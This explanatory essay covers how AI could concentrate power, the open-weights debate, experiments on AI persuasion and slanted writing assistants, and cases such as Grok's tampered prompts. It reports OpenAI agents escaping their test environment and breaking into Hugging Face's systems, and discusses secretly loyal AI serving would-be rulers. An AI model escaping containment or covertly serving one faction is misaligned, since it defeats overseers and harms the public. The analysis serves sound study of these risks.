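Stead and Hobbs divide the path to what they call extreme power concentration into three parts. AI lets one actor or a small group gain power, they use that power to disempower most people, and the new order becomes so entrenched that nobody can contest or reverse it. For example, a company that earned half the world's profits but obeyed elected governments would have gained power without disempowering most people. A junta that used AI to seize a country but fell two years later would have disempowered people without entrenching its rule.

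Evidence for one part doesn't carry over to the next. If each of the three had a 50% chance of happening once any earlier ones had happened, the chance of all three would be one in eight. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) applies similar reasoning to people who delegate more and more decisions to AI. Delegation doesn't make them permanently powerless as long as they can still overrule the system, replace it or change the institutions around it. Anyone who predicts permanent disempowerment has to explain how people would lose all of these options.

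### Why rulers have needed other people

In March 1920 right-wing troops occupied Berlin and proclaimed Wolfgang Kapp chancellor of Germany. Civil servants ignored his orders, the central bank wouldn't give him money and workers held a general strike. Kapp gave up after four days. In August 1991 Soviet hardliners who had detained Mikhail Gorbachev wanted an elite KGB unit to storm the Russian parliament building. The unit's officers refused, and the coup collapsed.

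Even dictators depend on supporters who could abandon or overthrow them, as MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) note in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. AI police and officials that followed only the dictator's orders would end that dependence. A company with an AI workforce could likewise ignore employees' threats to quit, like the one that helped bring Sam Altman back to OpenAI in 2023.

The need for other people's cooperation has always been an imperfect check on power. 80,000 Hours notes that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, most of whom didn't know they were building a bomb. The Khmer Rouge found enough willing helpers to kill a quarter of all Cambodians. Still, some coups have failed within days because people refused to cooperate, and no charter or constitution could have stopped those coups without people prepared to act on it.

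AI would have to be very capable to remove this check. Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* defines "powerful AI" as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and able to do whatever a person can do through a computer. Such an AI could do the work of a tax inspector or an intelligence analyst, but replacing soldiers would also take large numbers of drones and robots.

Someone trying to seize power with AI would also need the AI to obey them. 80,000 Hours points out that they might hold back for fear that it would turn on them. Better methods for making AI follow instructions would reduce many dangers, but they would also remove this deterrent unless developers taught the AI to refuse unlawful orders.

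To entrench a regime, an autocrat has to make it survive their own death, which most have failed to do. Francisco Franco chose Juan Carlos to carry on his regime in Spain, but the country held free elections within two years of Franco's death in 1975. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that a regime could instead save a copy of a perfectly loyal model and keep replacing its AI staff with fresh copies. Such staff would stay loyal, unlike Juan Carlos. But after the ruler's death, somebody would have to give them orders, or they would need instructions from the ruler that still made sense decades later. Heirs could fight over who gives the orders or what the instructions mean.

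### Routes to extreme concentration

80,000 Hours describes three routes to extreme concentration of power: seizing existing institutions, growing rich enough to bypass them, and interfering with what people know. The people it consulted disagree about which matters most.

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that institutions would be easier to seize if AI systems obeyed the head of an institution ahead of the law, if they were secretly loyal to some person or group, or if a few people had sole access to much stronger AI than anyone else. The argument holds only if armed forces or ministries rely on AI for work that people could now refuse to do, and if nobody with comparable AI notices in time or is able to resist.

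Mature democracies have almost never had coups, but that record is reassuring only as long as a coup needs many human helpers. Military competition could weaken that protection even if nobody intended it. Mills (2026) reports in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that Amodei said fully autonomous weapons may eventually be necessary to defend democracy if adversaries deploy them first. That may be true, but soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and the weapons that replaced them would refuse only if someone had designed them to.

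A company can grow rich without breaking any law. No country currently earns more than a quarter of the world's income, and no company earns even 1%. If a company reached 1% and then doubled its output every year while the rest of the world grew by 3%, it would produce more than everyone else combined after about seven years. If it grew by 30% a year, which would still be extraordinary for a company of that size, this would take about twenty years.

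MacAskill and Moorhouse try to show that annual doubling is possible. A $100,000 robot that worked five times the hours of a $50,000-a-year employee could bring in $250,000 a year. After $25,000 for electricity, repairs and other costs, it would pay for itself in less than six months, and its owner could then buy another. This calculation works only while a year of the employee's work still sells for $50,000, and millions of robots would soon push that price down. Factories also take time to build.

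The economic route also assumes that governments won't intervene, since a government could tax the company, break it up or take it over before it became so large. 80,000 Hours worries that governments would become less inclined to do this. If AI companies supplied most tax revenue, a government would have less selfish reason to keep its citizens healthy, educated and content. Citizens would lose political influence, much as they lose wages in *Gradual Disempowerment*.

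80,000 Hours considers distorted information the least studied route and doubts that it would be enough by itself, but it could stop people from noticing the other two. Companies might develop their best systems in secret, or events might move too fast for anyone without those systems to follow. AI advisers might also favour the companies that built them, whether or not anyone intended it.

In a hypothetical scenario from 80,000 Hours, an American president wants to block a merger that would put 60% of the country's AI computing power under one company. Economic models running on that company's AI predict a collapse if the merger is blocked, and the plan to block it is quietly dropped. Citizens who ask their own AI assistants get persuasive arguments that the merger serves the national interest. The scenario involves no coup, but it does require both leading companies' assistants to favor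 the merger, and it would fail if enough people trusted a competitor's assistant that didn't.

### When a small lead grows

A developer far ahead of all others would find each of these routes easier. Ordinary exponential growth doesn't produce such a lead by itself. If two firms' capabilities start at 1.1 and 1.0 and double every year, they reach about 1,126 and 1,024 after ten years, and the leader is still 10% ahead.

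MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that a lead widens if growth is super-exponential, meaning that the growth rate itself keeps rising. This could happen if better AI made AI research faster. A simple version is the equation

dx/dt = x²,

in which a developer with twice the capability x improves four times as fast. A developer that starts at x₀ reaches x₀/(1 − x₀t) at time t.

| Time t | Leader | Follower | Leader's capability ÷ follower's |
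|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 2.4 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| 0.8 | 9.2 | 5.0 | 1.8 |
| 0.9 | 110 | 10 | 11 |

The follower reaches the leader's starting point of 1.1 at t = 0.091 and stays exactly that far behind in time. If one unit of time were ten years, the gap would remain eleven months, but the leader could gain more and more in eleven months. The time gap is also constant in MacAskill and Moorhouse's own example, where two economies follow the curve e^(t²) with one of them a period ahead. The leading economy goes from about 20 times the size of the other at t = 1 to about 150 times at t = 2.

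For this reason, estimates of how far open-weight models trail the leaders are less reassuring than they look. If capability doubles every four months, the leaders are twice as capable as a model four months behind, but if it doubles every month, they are sixteen times as capable. The lag could stay the same for years while the difference in ability grew much larger.

No real quantity can follow dx/dt = x² for long, since the leader's capability would become infinite at t = 0.909. Whether the lead widens also depends on the exponent. With √x in place of x², doubling capability would speed up progress by only about 41%, and the 10% lead would shrink to less than 2% by t = 10. The disagreement is therefore about whether AI gets better at research faster than the remaining research gets harder. The equation also leaves out researchers' need for chips and electricity, the weeks that some experiments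 take regardless of who or what runs them, and copying, which helps followers.

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the feedback to be strong. The world's human research effort grows by less than 5% a year. They estimate that the effective computing behind AI training, a measure that counts better methods as well as more chips, has been growing more than tenfold a year. They argue that once AI did as much research as people do, total research effort would grow far faster than it ever has.

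By June 2026 AI was writing most of the code at major AI companies, according to an essay by Amodei. Coding is only one part of AI research, though. If it took 60% of the time in a research project and AI reduced that to nothing, the other 40% would remain, so research would go two and a half times as fast and further improvements in coding would add nothing. In 2025 AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that writes and tests programs, made one component of Gemini's training 23% faster, which shortened the training as a whole by 1%. Models have improved a lot since then, but the same limit applies until AI can also choose the experiments and interpret their results well.

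The lead in AI has changed hands several times, which is mildly reassuring. Google and OpenAI overtook each other repeatedly in the winter of 2025–26, and Mills reports that by November 2026 many people regarded Anthropic as the leader. If a small lead already made it much easier to pull further ahead, one company should have stayed in front. But we can infer little from this about what would happen once AI did nearly all of the research.

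### Why power might stay dispersed

AI capabilities such as persuasion or AI research might level off well below what these arguments assume. 80,000 Hours accepts this possibility and adds that existing laws might be enough to spread the gains and prevent abuses.

MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that institutions would have time to respond. If a century's events fitted into a decade, the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours instead of 13 days. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, thought he and his colleagues would have chosen a much riskier course if they had been given only 24 hours to decide. Officials with good AI advisers could work faster, though, and a legislature can set rules before a crisis begins. The objection that institutions would step in is fairly convincing for slow economic concentration, which would leave years for taxes and antitrust cases, but much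 less so for a coup.

Competitors might also catch up. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 shocked Silicon Valley in July by approaching the performance of the best American models. But a few equally strong companies or governments could disempower everybody else. For example, two dictatorships that kept pace with each other would stop each other from ruling the world without making their own people any freer.

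Today's powerful people have strong reason to resist extreme concentration, which 80,000 Hours argues would hurt almost everyone, including most of them. Governments also have the means to resist it. They already have courts, soldiers and tax inspectors, and Chinese regulators stopped Ant Group's listing with a single decision. However, more state oversight of AI developers would make a takeover by a company harder but could make one by officials easier.

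Some countermeasures could make things worse. Publicity about AI coups might give ambitious people ideas, or convince them to seize power before somebody else does. 80,000 Hours therefore prefers measures that a power-seeker would find hard to misuse, such as auditing models for hidden loyalties or requiring developers to disclose what their systems can do. It also advises most people to keep the risk in mind for now instead of working on it directly.

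A more radical objection is that life under extreme concentration might be pleasant. AI could make everyone rich, and rulers who felt completely secure would have less reason to torture dissidents. 80,000 Hours isn't persuaded, and I can't offer evidence that rulers become kind once they feel secure.

Even well-meaning rulers would make mistakes, and nobody could correct them. 80,000 Hours asks readers to imagine if the moral blind spots of the Victorians or the Romans had become permanent policy.

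### The case for few holders

Some people who take these concerns seriously still think fewer organisations should have the strongest AI. A developer with no competitors could spend another six months testing a model without losing customers. In 2013, Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled a race in which the first team to finish wins and each team can go faster by taking fewer precautions. In their model, adding teams could raise the risk of disaster, especially when speed depended more on taking risks than on skill.

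Developers describe this pressure too. In September 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep going at full speed for much longer. *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI had paused some of its frontier development after its agents escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* (Cheng, 2026) calls Anthropic and OpenAI's support for a slowdown a rare moment of agreement. Such a slowdown is much easier to negotiate among five developers than among fifty.

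Misuse is also less likely when fewer organisations hold dangerous models. Grey and Segerie (2025) warn in *The AI Risk Spectrum* that one determined person with AI might do harm that once required a team of experts. Suppose each organisation with a dangerous model had an independent 1% chance per year of letting someone cause a catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe in a year would be about 5% with five such organisations and 63% with a hundred.

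That calculation assumes that one failure is enough to cause a catastrophe. This is much more plausible for a pandemic, which can't be undone once it has spread, than for an attempted coup, which others can defeat. If there were only one holder, nobody else would have comparable AI to resist an abuse, so a 1% chance of abuse could be a 1% chance of permanent rule. The number of holders that minimizes the risk of a pandemic may therefore be far too small to protect against tyranny.

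The race to become the only holder of advanced AI could also be more dangerous than having a single holder. 80,000 Hours argues that developers and governments would take greater risks to win if they expected the winner to control everything. Regulation or an international agreement might slow the race without leaving a single winner.

### The case for wide access

"Wide access" can mean that a company lets a billion people use a model on its own servers, gives outside researchers a closer look at it, or publishes its weights. Of these, only publishing the weights prevents the company from later cutting people off, but it also prevents the company from withdrawing the model if it turns out to be dangerous.

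In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the data company Databricks, accepts that advanced AI could help people build biological weapons. Konwinski still objects to a "permissioned frontier", where scientists can do leading research only by joining one of a few private laboratories. Konwinski argues that medicine and aviation became safer because many people could find mistakes and challenge assumptions, and wants public and philanthropic money to pay for a shared research organisation with enough computing power to work near the frontier.

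The comparison with aviation supports giving access to investigators more than giving it to everyone. Airlines became safer partly because independent experts could examine wreckage and publish what they found, and this didn't require giving passengers access to the controls. A research commons could similarly give hundreds of independent scientists access without publishing the weights of the most dangerous models.

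Many companies, including Nvidia, Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (24 July 2026). They argue that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure, and that outsiders can't detect some faults in closed models, while many teams can examine an open one. They also say that defenders need AI as good as the attackers'. They admit that developers lose control of weights once they release them and that modified versions are hard to trace.

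Several signatories would profit from wider use of open models. Nvidia sells chips to whoever runs them, and Google and OpenAI signed the letter while depending on closed models for their business, as Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) notes. The signatories' interests are a reason to look for evidence that the letter doesn't provide, but they don't make its argument wrong.

Amodei replied three days later in a post for Anthropic. He wrote that open weights widen access and strengthen competition for some uses, but that he saw no reason to assume broad access helps defenders more than attackers. In biology it might help attackers more, because they could act quickly while a defence could take years. Even Operation Warp Speed, the American programme for Covid vaccines, took a huge logistical effort.

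Amodei's example is persuasive for biology but less so for software, where a company that finds a flaw in its own program can often repair it within days and send the repair to every customer. Defenders gain most if they get a strong model before attackers do, which favours delaying general release rather than restricting access permanently. The London law firm Mishcon de Reya considers Amodei's cybersecurity concerns credible but warns that restrictions could favour large AI companies and wouldn't stop sophisticated attackers.

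Much of the conflict eases if the rules apply to dangerous abilities instead of to all strong models. A developer could keep detailed help with pathogens from the public and still publish a model that writes contracts. This works only if developers can remove an ability so thoroughly that users can't easily restore it, which can't be assumed without testing. For abilities too dangerous to publish, 80,000 Hours suggests sharing access with several trusted bodies, such as Congress and independent auditors, so that no company or agency has sole access.

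### What Altman and Amodei disagree about

The press often presents Altman as the defender of liberty and Amodei as the defender of safety. Their own words are less tidy.

In August, Altman criticised people who would trade liberty for safety. He didn't name Amodei, but reporters at SiliconANGLE and TechRadar linked the criticism to him. Three weeks later, Altman named two developments that could derail AI: losing control of its alignment and concentrating too much power. He also welcomed a federal safety framework, according to Revell (2026), in *Sam Altman identifies two biggest risks facing AI's future*.

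Amodei has long warned about the power of companies like his own. In January 2026 he called them the "next tier of risk" after authoritarian governments (quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, 2026). He wrote that these companies own data centres, understand the models best, reach many millions of people, and could use their products to brainwash users. He asked for close scrutiny of how AI companies govern themselves.

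Both men also fear that authoritarian states will use AI to entrench themselves. Stan (2026), in *Sam Altman renews his ‘democratic AI’ pitch*, traces Altman's argument to a 2024 newspaper article, where he presented a choice between AI led by America and its allies and AI that strengthens authoritarian rule. Amodei calls such rule his primary concern. He wants to keep advanced chips out of China and stop companies there from distilling American models on an industrial scale. If these measures worked, they would weaken one possible tyrant and increase the lead of American companies, including Anthropic.

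OpenAI and Anthropic differed most clearly in July over open weights. OpenAI signed the open letter and Anthropic didn't, but Amodei wrote that Anthropic had "never advocated for a ban" on open-weight models. He wants mandatory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, before its release. The companies' employees aren't clearly split into two sides either. Willison (2026) notes that four days after the open letter, 1,324 people at frontier AI companies signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier*, including OpenAI's Pachocki.

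By November the argument had moved to how much people should let AI decide. Altman said, "I want people to have the agency over the future." Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, rejected a "handover" of society to AI. Mills, relying partly on unnamed sources, presents both remarks as criticism of a view common at Anthropic, but notes that critics hadn't named the company in public.

Amodei said in February that in life-critical cases "we really want to turn it over" to AI. He has also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if AI would decide better. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that Amodei has often argued for human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

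Letting AI make decisions is different from letting a few people control AI, though the first can lead to the second. A hospital that lets a model choose drug doses has delegated a medical judgement. If every hospital uses the same company's model and no longer employs anyone who could choose doses without it, the company has gained power over all of them. Hospitals could delegate just as much with less risk if they used several companies' models and kept enough trained staff to overrule them.

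Scott (2026) argues in *Big Tech's Debate Over "Open" and "Safe" AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned* that the industry's opposing camps are heading for the same future. That is slightly unfair to the signatories of the July letter, who object to leaving critical technology with a few providers, and to Amodei, who wants the government to require tests. But neither the letter nor Amodei's reply proposed giving users or citizens a vote on what the models do.

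## Experiments on what happens when many people rely on the same few models

Whoever decides what a model says may also influence what its users believe and write. Researchers have tried to measure that influence, mostly by paying people recruited online to talk or write with a model for about ten minutes.

### Chatbots told to persuade

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of these experiments, with 76,977 British adults and 19 models. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model that the researchers had told to argue one side, and rated it again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and moved opinion about nine points towards the model's side, compared with a control group that had no such conversation. A month later, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's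 effect remained.

Nine points is an average movement along a scale, so it doesn't mean that 9% of people changed sides.

Much of a model's persuasiveness came from post-training, in which a developer teaches the model how to respond. Two versions of GPT-4o, which the researchers believed to be equally large, differed in persuasiveness by 3.5 points in a direct comparison. The researchers estimated that using ten times the training compute of 2025 frontier models would add only 1.6 points. A developer could therefore make its model noticeably more persuasive without outsiders seeing what it had changed.

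Developers of smaller models can also build persuasive AI. A small open-weight model became more persuasive when researchers added a second model that picked the most persuasive of at least 12 possible replies. Its effect rose from about six points to nine, which matched the older version of GPT-4o. Persuasive AI is therefore probably less concentrated than computing capacity.

The most persuasive models made the most factual claims, but their claims were not the most accurate. When the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to rely on facts and evidence, its share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%.

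In a follow-up, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared newer models with 56 elite debaters, who chose the issues and spent about eight paid hours preparing. The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points, and the models moved it 4.6 points more. After coaching, the debaters matched the AI only when the researchers made it write as slowly and briefly as a person. The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can deliver in a short time.

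When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among those who replied, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. One conversation is therefore unlikely to change many people's politics permanently. But people talk to assistants every day, and the experiments didn't test whether repeated conversations sustain the effect or add to it.

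Hackenburg and colleagues point out that a model's developer could gain influence even if everyone had equal access to the model. For example, if both sides in a referendum used the same chatbot to talk to voters, its developer could affect the result without running a campaign, by making the chatbot argue well for one side and decline to argue for the other.

### Writing assistants with a slant

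Many people let software suggest their next sentence. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. A third wrote without help. The others saw suggestions from GPT-3, which the researchers had secretly instructed to favour one side.

People whose assistant favored one side were about twice as likely to argue that side as people who wrote alone. The slant also affected their answers to a survey afterward, in which 45% of those whose assistant praised social media said it was good for society, compared with 35% of those without an assistant. Some participants probably accepted suggestions to finish sooner, since the fastest writers shifted most, but people who spent four to six minutes writing shifted too.

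Few participants noticed the slant. Of those who agreed with the assistant, 10% thought its suggestions were unbalanced, compared with 30% of those who disagreed with it.

Sterling Williams-Ceci, Maurice Jakesch and colleagues tested the idea again with newer models and 2,582 people (Dolan 2026, *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*). In the first of two experiments, an assistant that favoured standardised testing moved opinion by nearly half a point on a five-point scale. Opinions shifted even among people who accepted none of its suggested words. Reading the same arguments as a list had a weaker effect.

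In the second experiment, the researchers measured participants' opinions weeks beforehand and used four other topics, including the death penalty and fracking. They warned some participants about the bias before the task and told others about it afterwards, but neither step reduced the shift, according to Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*. The researchers measured only short-term effects, so the shift may fade as the chatbots' effect did.

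*Reactive Writers* (2026) offers a possible explanation. Its participants accepted only ideas they agreed with, but a slanted assistant had selected which ideas they saw. A newspaper editor similarly influences which issues readers think about, though readers usually know there is an editor.

Warnings seem to work better when a chatbot is openly trying to persuade someone. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, people discussed a mistaken belief about economics with ChatGPT, and the model persuaded them less if they thought it was politically biased. People may find it easier to discount an opponent's argument than a suggestion that appears in the middle of their own sentence.

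### The difference between being able to influence people and doing it

In all of these experiments, researchers told the model what to argue. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) tested models without such instructions. In the study, 4,088 Americans were asked either to discuss policy proposals for about ten minutes with one of six models, each from a different developer, or to chat about travel as a control. About 44% of those who discussed policy said the conversation had changed their views, but the measured shifts were modest compared with those from models told to persuade.

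The direction of the shifts was fairly reassuring, since opinion tended to move as it had in earlier deliberative polls, in which randomly chosen citizens read balanced material, question experts and discuss an issue. Unlike those polls, however, the chatbots didn't narrow the gap between Democrats and Republicans.

These results describe the models as their developers had set them up in 2025. Jakesch and colleagues slanted their model with a hidden instruction of a sentence or two. A developer could do the same, or train the slant into the model. The experiments can't show how often developers do this, though companies have changed real models' political answers.

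The experiments may also overstate how much influence a developer could have, because participants were paid to take part. Outside a study, most people could close a chatbot rather than discuss immigration with it for 15 minutes. A slanted writing assistant would be harder to avoid, since people already use such tools for email and school essays.

### Whether people's work becomes more alike

A model can influence a whole population even if nobody intends it to. Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, gave some short-story writers ideas from a language model. Readers judged those stories to be better written and more creative, especially when the writer was less creative to begin with. But the stories resembled one another more than stories written without the model's help, so readers got less variety even though each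 writer had good reason to use the model's ideas.

*How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) describes similar results from two experiments on other tasks. In one, writing with a model made different people's argumentative essays more alike. In the other, people who used a model felt more productive, but their ideas were more similar to one another's.

Using models from different companies may not restore variety. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) asked 1,501 British adults to write paragraphs about political proposals. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote another version of each, based on the writer's rating, notes or paragraph. Writers could edit the AI version until it reflected their opinion, but they edited it only 23% of the time. They preferred it to their own paragraph 63% of the time.

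About 10,000 readers then rated the paragraphs without knowing who or what had written them. With AI help, the same writers seemed 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident on 100-point scales. They also seemed richer, better educated and more like one another. All three models had these effects, and no two models had significant effects in opposite directions on any measure.

Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, found the same kind of agreement in editing. They asked models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to revise 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The students' own revisions had made small changes in many directions, while the models made larger changes and all three moved the essays in a similar direction, even when told to make only minimal edits.

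The same researchers ran a trial in which 100 people wrote about whether money leads to happiness. Essays by people who relied heavily on AI were nearly 70% more likely to stay neutral. This is weaker evidence, because fewer than 30 people were heavy users and they decided for themselves how much to use it. The result also seems to conflict with the finding that AI makes writers look more extreme. One possible reason is that the models in the British study were always given the writer's position, while someone who asks for a whole essay may never have stated one.

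The best-known claim that models from different companies give the same answers comes from *Artificial Hivemind* (2025). In its main example, many models were asked for a metaphor about time, and their answers supposedly fell into just two groups. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) re-examined this example in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* and found more than two groups. They also objected that the original study compared answers to one request with answers to unrelated requests, since any two metaphors about time will resemble each other more than either resembles a recipe.

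Much of the similarity between the models' answers disappeared under a stricter comparison, but some remained. Schaeffer and colleagues also got more varied answers by changing the instructions. The claim that models share a single imagination therefore looks exaggerated, though their answers seem to overlap more than the shared question alone would explain.

### One mistake repeated by every employer

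Similar mistakes can do more harm than similar metaphors, because they can shut someone out of a job market. Suppose ten employers each wrongly reject a qualified applicant with probability 0.2. If their mistakes are independent, all ten reject the applicant with probability 0.2¹⁰, or about once in ten million. If all ten use the same model in the same way, they all reject the applicant one time in five.

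This can happen even if the employers use different models. Suppose there is a 5% chance that something about the application, such as an unusual career break, misleads every model on the market. Otherwise, the models err independently, often enough to keep each employer's total error rate at 20%.

| How the ten employers' mistakes are related | Average number of wrong rejections | Chance that all ten reject |
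|---|---|---|
| Independent | 2 | About 1 in 10 million |
| A shared flaw in 5% of cases | 2 | About 1 in 20 |
| One model, used the same way | 2 | 1 in 5 |

In the middle row, the correlation between any two employers' mistakes is only about 0.2, so even a weak correlation can make rejection by every employer far more likely. An employer checking its own error rate would see 20% in all three cases and have no reason to suspect a problem.

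Employers can also lose when they all use the same algorithm. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that each firm may gain by adopting a more accurate algorithm, yet firms may hire worse people once they have all adopted it.

To see how, suppose two firms each hire one of three applicants, only one of whom is excellent, and a coin toss decides which firm chooses first. Each firm's own recruiter ranks the excellent applicant first 60% of the time, second 20% and last 20%. An algorithm available to both firms ranks that applicant first 75% of the time, second 8% and last 17%. If both firms use their recruiters, the first to choose hires the excellent applicant 60% of the time. In the other 40% of cases, the second firm's recruiter independently judges the two who remain and picks the excellent applicant 70% of the time. One of the firms therefore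 hires the excellent applicant in 88% of cases (60% + 0.4 × 70%).

If both firms use the algorithm, the second firm has to take the second name on the same list, so one of them hires the excellent applicant in only 83% of cases (75% + 8%). Neither firm wants to return to its recruiter while the other keeps the algorithm, because its own chance of hiring that applicant would fall from 41.5% to about 39%.

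*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the worst possible loss in a similar hiring market and concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare. Monoculture could still seriously harm individuals. If every firm rejects one good applicant and hires another equally good one, total welfare hardly changes, but the first applicant has no job.

*Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) describes work suggesting that this harm is partly avoidable. Many models can be equally accurate at the same task yet disagree about particular people. Employers could therefore use different models without becoming less accurate on average, if such models were available to them.

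### How often different models are wrong together

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a four-option question, two models picking wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so part of the agreement may come from the questions rather than from similarities between the models.

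Models from the same developer or with the same underlying design shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, so a customer who switches from one leading model to another may get a less independent judgement than they would expect from a different company.

Errors in forecasting look even more alike. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini when they estimated the probability of 568 events. These figures can overstate how similar the models are, because every forecaster faces the same surprises. Two people who knew nothing and answered roughly 50% to every question would also have almost perfectly correlated errors, because both would be too low whenever an event happened and too high whenever it didn't.

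*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that this difficulty affects all such measurements. Whether models agree "too much" depends on how much we would expect independent models to agree, and on which models and questions a researcher includes. There is good evidence that leading models share errors, but no single number measures how many they share.

### Why several firms may not give several views

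Even without cooperating, competing developers train their models on much of the same public text and tune them to please human raters, who tend to reward the same qualities. Some developers also train on the outputs of other companies' models.

Someone who asks three chatbots a question and gets the same answer from each may feel that they have checked it three times. If each is wrong 20% of the time and their errors are independent, all three will be wrong 0.8% of the time. With the 5% shared flaw from the hiring example, all three will be wrong about 5.4% of the time. That is still much safer than relying on one chatbot, but the risk is nearly seven times what it would be if the errors were independent.

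Competition between firms offers some protection against a deliberate slant. If one developer made its model favour a political party, users and journalists could notice that its answers differed from those of rival models. But comparing answers would not reveal a slant that all the models shared.

Competition may even preserve a fault that models share, because a company could lose customers if its fix also removed something they liked. Most writers told Röttger and colleagues that they didn't want AI to make their politics look more extreme. In a later experiment, the researchers generated several versions of each paragraph and used the one that best preserved the writer's position. This cut the exaggeration by more than half, but the writing also seemed less clear and confident, and the share of writers who preferred the AI version fell from 59% to 49%.

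## Cases in which a firm, a person or a government changed what AI said or who could use it

Jakesch and colleagues slanted their writing assistant with a sentence or two of hidden instructions. In 2025 someone at Elon Musk's xAI did much the same to Grok, a chatbot that answers questions in public on Musk's social network, X.

### Grok and its owner's opinions

A chatbot's system prompt is a set of instructions that the developer puts before every conversation. Changing it takes minutes and affects every user at once. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone changed Grok's prompt to make it give a particular response on a political topic, according to an xAI statement in 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025). For a few hours that day, Grok kept bringing up the conspiracy theory that South Africa is committing a genocide of white people. When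 a baseball podcast asked about a player's statistics, Grok answered and then added a monologue about attacks on white farmers. Wiggers (2025) reported in *xAI blames Grok’s obsession with white genocide on an ‘unauthorized modification’* that Grok replied this way to dozens of posts, though many more people could read the replies.

xAI called the change unauthorised. Somebody had got round its review process for prompts, and the company undid the change, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). xAI did not name the person. Musk had himself accused South African politicians of pushing for genocide, as SpaceDaily notes, so the slant matched the owner's views, but there is no public evidence that he ordered it. When a user asked Grok why it kept raising the subject, it replied that its creators had told it to. Chatbots are unreliable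 guides to their own behaviour. This reply does fit xAI's admission that the prompt was to blame, but it doesn't help to identify who wrote the instruction.

xAI had given the same explanation for an incident that February, as The Decoder (2025) points out. In that case, Grok's prompt had told it to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Either xAI's controls failed twice in three months, or the company uses the word "unauthorised" rather loosely. After the May incident it began publishing Grok's prompts, and it invited the public to comment on every change, IT-Online reports. xAI has not promised to follow those comments, and a published prompt can't reveal a slant that comes from training.

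On 11 July 2025, Willison described in *Grok* (2025) asking the new Grok 4 for a one-word answer on whether it supported Israel or Palestine. Before answering, the model searched X for Musk's posts about the conflict. In an explanation Willison quotes, xAI said the model had reasoned that it had no opinions of its own but, as xAI's product, should find out what the company or Musk thought. If that is right, the fault did not come from a rogue instruction. xAI had changed the prompt by 15 July, according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025).

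An owner may therefore influence a model's answers without giving any order, because the model has learned who owns it. Musk has also intervened openly. That same month, Grok named misinformation as the biggest threat to Western civilisation. Musk apologised on X for the "idiotic" response and promised to fix it, and the next day Grok named low birth rates instead, the New York Times later reported.

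Users could complain about all of this, and xAI corrected two of the faults within days of the complaints. It did so only because it was embarrassed or agreed with them. Nobody outside the company could overrule Musk when he wanted the new answer.

### The Department of War's punishment of Anthropic

In 2026 the United States government tried to remove limits that Anthropic had placed on its model, Claude. The military used Claude under terms that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and attack targets without a human decision. In autumn 2025 the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept those two.

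The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the most detailed public account of what followed. On 24 February Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would declare the company a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Dario Amodei refused two days later.

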